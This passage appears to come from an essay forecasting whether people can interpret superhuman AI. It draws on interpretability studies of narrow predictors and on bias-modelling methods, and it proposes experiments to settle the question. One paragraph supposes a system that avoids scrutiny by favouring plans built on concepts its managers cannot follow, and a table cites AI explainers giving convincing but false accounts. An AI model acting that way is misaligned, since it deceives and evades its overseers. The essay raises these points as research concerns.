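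All three signs are debatable. Breadth would get a plus if broad training mostly removed the diffuse correlations that may be why the retinal researchers failed. The explainer would get a minus if a talking system mostly misled people.

| Vocabulary | Breadth | Explainer | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.75 | 0.56 |
| −1 | +0.5 | +0.75 | 0.77 |
| −1 | +0.5 | −0.75 | 0.43 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.22 |

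Changing only the sign for breadth moves the forecast from well below 0.73 to slightly above it. If the sign for vocabulary were also positive, because general systems learn human words from the start, the forecast could be as high as 0.96. Refining the sizes of the shifts is of little use while the signs are in dispute.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this kind of adjustment on real data in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). They wanted to know how well routine injections of an antibody called anti-D prevent a harmful immune reaction in pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Eight studies had compared treated and untreated women, but only one was randomised, and the doses and populations varied. Four assessors judged the likely size and direction of every bias in each study, and how unsure they were about it.

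A study lacks rigour if it measures its own subject badly, and lacks relevance if its subject differs from the one people care about. The predictors have both problems. A retinal effect size fell from 1.07 to 0.27 on a larger sample, which is a problem of rigour. Ophthalmologists already had a word for the optic disc, which is a problem of relevance and would remain one even if every retinal study had been perfect.

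Before the adjustment, the studies together gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning that treatment cut the odds of the reaction by 72%. Adjusting for biases that could be present whether or not the treatment worked moved the estimate to 0.29. Adjusting for biases that scale with the treatment's effect, such as a difference in dose, then moved it to 0.25. The estimate changed little overall, but its variance almost tripled, which widened the interval to 0.11 to 0.56 and lost about as much information as removing 60% of the cases would have.

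Uncertainty about the shifts accumulates even when shifts in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each of the earlier shifts of −1, −0.5 and +0.75 could easily be wrong by 1 in either direction, independently of the others. The central forecast is still 0.56, but the range with a two-in-three chance of containing the answer is 0.18 to 0.88. A simpler method is to weight each study by a quality score, but this can only reduce a biased study's influence, not shift its result. Turner and colleagues consider the method inadequate, partly because a score ignores the direction of a bias.

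Turner and colleagues also say that selective publication needs attention first. The published attempts to explain predictors are not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to write up an attempt that found something.

### Easier cases and harder cases

Knowing which of two cases is easier can help a forecaster even if they don't know by how much. The aflatoxin researchers found less of the characteristic DNA damage in rats than in humans, so the effect in rats could serve as a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott adds that a sceptic would also want to test rat cells in a dish, in case the difference came from the dish and not the species.

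Political scientists use similar reasoning to draw conclusions from a single case. Levy's *Case Studies* calls one form of it the Sinatra inference ("if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere"). A theory that succeeds where it seemed least likely to hold probably holds elsewhere too. The inverse applies to a theory that fails where it seemed most likely to hold. Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison treated as the best case for the theory that a state behaves like one rational person. The evidence contradicted many of the theory's predictions. The same result in a routine budget dispute would have been unsurprising and would have damaged the theory much less.

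If scientific predictors are the easier case, people's failures with them carry over to superhuman systems but their successes do not. The invented 0.73 is then an upper bound. Nobody has established a cause in any of the three real cases, so a forecaster should expect people to struggle with causes in superhuman systems too, and should not be much reassured that researchers could name some of the features. If predictors are the harder case, the successes carry over instead. Then 0.73 is a lower bound, the partial naming is encouraging, and the missing causes are only weak evidence that people will struggle with superhuman systems.

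Failure to interpret the narrow predictors would predict failure with superhuman AI only if the predictors were easier to interpret in every way that affects the outcome, and success would predict success only if they were harder in every such way. They were easier in that the scientists had a vocabulary and labels, but some of the networks may have had no compact concept to find, which would make them harder. Neither result safely carries over, because a missing concept might explain a failure and the vocabulary might explain a success.

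Optimists would have a much weaker case if people could not learn a compact concept that a network certainly contained, despite good tools, patient explainers and a field with plenty of vocabulary. Pessimists would have a weaker case if people learned a concept that had no name, few examples and no outside way to check an answer. The published record contains neither result. The chess study with AlphaZero comes about halfway to the second, because its concepts lacked names but not examples or an outside way to check answers.

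### One concept, one plan or a whole system

The invented 15 out of 20 depends on an unstated decision about what counts as success. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior and counts partial naming as success has three successes in the three real networks, so the probability of success in the next case is (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 0.80. A forecaster with the same prior and the same networks who requires an established cause has no successes, so the probability is 0.20. A forecast of "legibility" could mean either one unless it names the grade.

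It matters just as much whether the forecast is for a single concept or for everything a decision depends on. Suppose that people can translate each of a system's concepts with a probability of 0.95, which is far better than the record for scientific predictors. A plan for reorganising a company might rest on 50 of them. If the concepts are independent, the chance that people can translate all 50 is

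0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

To have a 50% chance of translating all 50 concepts, people would need about a 98.6% chance of translating each one. So they could be right that nearly every concept is learnable and still almost never be able to follow a whole plan.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Translations of concepts from the same field will often succeed or fail together, because learning one concept gives people the words and examples for the next. Suppose four plans in five use familiar kinds of concept, each translatable with a probability of 0.99, and the fifth uses strange kinds, each translatable with a probability of 0.79. The average is still 0.95, but people can now translate everything in about 48% of plans, because most of the failures are in the plans with strange concepts. In those plans, people would typically miss about ten concepts out of 50.

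The 8% figure is also less discouraging because people may not need to translate all 50 concepts. If each concept has an independent 0.95 chance of being translated, people would translate at least 45 about 96% of the time. Nine features accounted for most of what Pleiades' classifier did, and a manager who understood the nine most important concepts in a plan might be in a good position to approve it. Managers already approve plans from engineers and lawyers on that basis.

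Whether 45 good translations are enough depends on which five concepts are missing. The gap doesn't matter if those five affect the order in which offices move, but if one of them determines when the system tells its managers about a problem, the other 45 don't make up for it. A system trying to avoid scrutiny could also prefer plans that rely on the concepts people can't follow. The average would then be unreliable, because the system would be selecting which concepts its plans used.

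### The direction of each difference

Each of the three differences has more than one effect, and they don't all bear on the same grade of legibility.

| Difference in the general system | Effect on the forecast | Evidence | Grade most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad target: no fixed set of labels to score an explanation against | Lowers it | Strong, because it follows from what labels are | Reproducing the performance |
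| Broad target: the narrow networks may have had no concept to find | Weakens their failures | Moderate: X-ray patches, retinal arithmetic, simulated orbits | Naming and explaining the cause |
| Broad target: concepts may be clearer or stranger | Unknown | Weak and mixed | Naming |
| Vocabulary: no established words, measurements or databases for new concepts | Lowers it | Moderate: protein features, with no direct test | Naming |
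| Vocabulary: few examples to show people | Lowers it | Weak, because nobody has tested it | Teaching |
| Explainer: AI help with research and teaching | Raises it a little | Moderate for mathematics, weak elsewhere | Naming and teaching |
| Explainer: convincing but false accounts | Lowers it | Moderate: experiments on language models | Naming |
| Explainer: more concepts and less time to study them | Lowers it for whole systems | Strong on the quantity, weak on the effect | All four |

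The direction of the adjustment is clearest for reproducing performance. Researchers fell short in the retinal and X-ray cases even with a single number as their target, so a forecaster should expect less success with a general system, except on particular tasks with known answers.

The differences that affect naming are more evenly balanced. The lack of established words should lower the forecast for concepts that are new to everyone, but AI assistants could test far more candidate names than a team of ophthalmologists ever will, which should raise it. The net effect is probably to lower the forecast for a really new concept, because testing more names helps little if they all come from the old vocabulary. For a concept people already have, naming may not lower the forecast at all.

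The retinal and chess results are modestly encouraging about teaching AI concepts to people. Better tutors should help, at least with concepts that come with examples and an outside check on people's answers.

Past failures to get causal explanations from narrow predictors should mostly be given less weight, without moving the forecast in either direction, because the networks may never have learned the causes. Forecasters should therefore stay near their priors on this point, though those priors may differ widely from person to person.

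Help from superhuman systems could change how explanation is done so thoroughly that some of the record would be out of date. Steel's book describes a change of this kind in a Malaysian village, where an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Nearly everyone gained at first. Then landowners needed faster harvests and rented machines instead of hiring workers, so the feasts and bonuses that had secured the villagers' labour lost their purpose. A wage forecast based on the old arrangements would have been wrong, even if the forecaster had understood them perfectly. The possibility of such a change is a reason to give the record less weight, even where the direction of the change is unclear.

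### Tests that would decide between the views

The most direct test of breadth would give a narrow model and a general model the same task. Researchers could train several networks to predict sex from retinal photographs, then adapt a general model that handles text and images until it predicts sex equally well from the same photographs. Accuracy must be equal because a better model may simply have found more cues. The same team would then use the same tools on both kinds of model to count how many internal features account for most of the performance, and test whether people can learn to use those features. The record of narrow predictors would look too pessimistic about general models if the general model relied on fewer and more teachable features, and too optimistic if its features were more numerous or harder to teach. RumiFold and the narrower protein model ESM-C come close to such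 a pair, and RumiFold had the smaller share of features with labels. But the two had different training and inputs, so breadth may not be the reason.

One model of each kind would not be enough, since two networks can differ by chance. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied how far a finding about one language model extends to others. He tracked attention heads that focus on the previous token (a word or part of a word) across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads tended to emerge at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their position in the network was much less consistent. The retinal comparison should therefore use several runs and several sizes, and should match features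 by what they do, not by where they are. Even then, looking at the previous token is among a language model's most basic skills, and a cue for telling sex from a retinal image may not reappear as reliably.

To measure how much vocabulary matters, researchers could withhold it from some of the explainers. One team would get a network and the field's textbooks, standard measurements and databases. Another would get the network, the images and a ruler. Ophthalmologists can't forget what an optic disc is, so the second team would have to come from other fields, and its members would also lack the experts' practice with such images. A cleaner version would use artificial organisms, with a planted concept that determines the label. No participant would know the concept at the start, and only half would receive a glossary that covers it. The researchers would know the right answer and could score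 naming and teaching separately. If the group without the glossary named the concept less often but taught it just as well, that would support the hopeful reading of the chess study. If the group did badly at both, the successes with scientific predictors would be a poor guide to fields that don't yet have words for their concepts.

Researchers could give AI explainers the same test, and could also train a language model only on text from before scientists named a particular concept. They could then ask the model to explain a network that uses that concept and compare its explanation with the one scientists eventually reached. They would have to strictly exclude all later text, since a single modern textbook could spoil the experiment.

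The third test would track how well models teach people as the models get stronger. The AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a useful standard for this in 1988, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends it for AI systems that do science. Michie called machine learning weak if the machine only predicts better as it sees more data, and strong if it also states explicitly what it has learned. Learning is ultra-strong if the machine also teaches people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone. The chess study lacked this comparison with studying the data alone. The comparison also gives some protection against persuasive but false explanations, if the test problems are chosen to expose them.

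Board games are a good place to start because programs range from slightly better than the best humans to far better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that superhuman models can now justify their Go moves in English, which makes Go especially suitable. For each strength of program, one group of players would study its moves with explanations, another would study the same moves without them, and a third would spend the same time on ordinary game records. The groups would need to be large, because reliably distinguishing a success rate of 47% from one of 37% takes nearly 400 answers per group. The four grandmasters in the chess study gave 51 after their training. Researchers could later do the same with successive general models in a science, and count how often people taught by each model could predict results or design experiments that they couldn't before.

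The researchers should record how long people took to learn as well as how much they gained. If the gains held up but people needed more hours to learn from each new program, that would fit Olah's expectation that concepts become harder to master while staying useful. If the gains disappeared once programs reached a certain strength, however long people studied, that would favour Conitzer's comparison with ants. If neither the gains nor the hours changed much across a wide range of program strengths, the record of today's predictors would deserve more weight than its critics give it.
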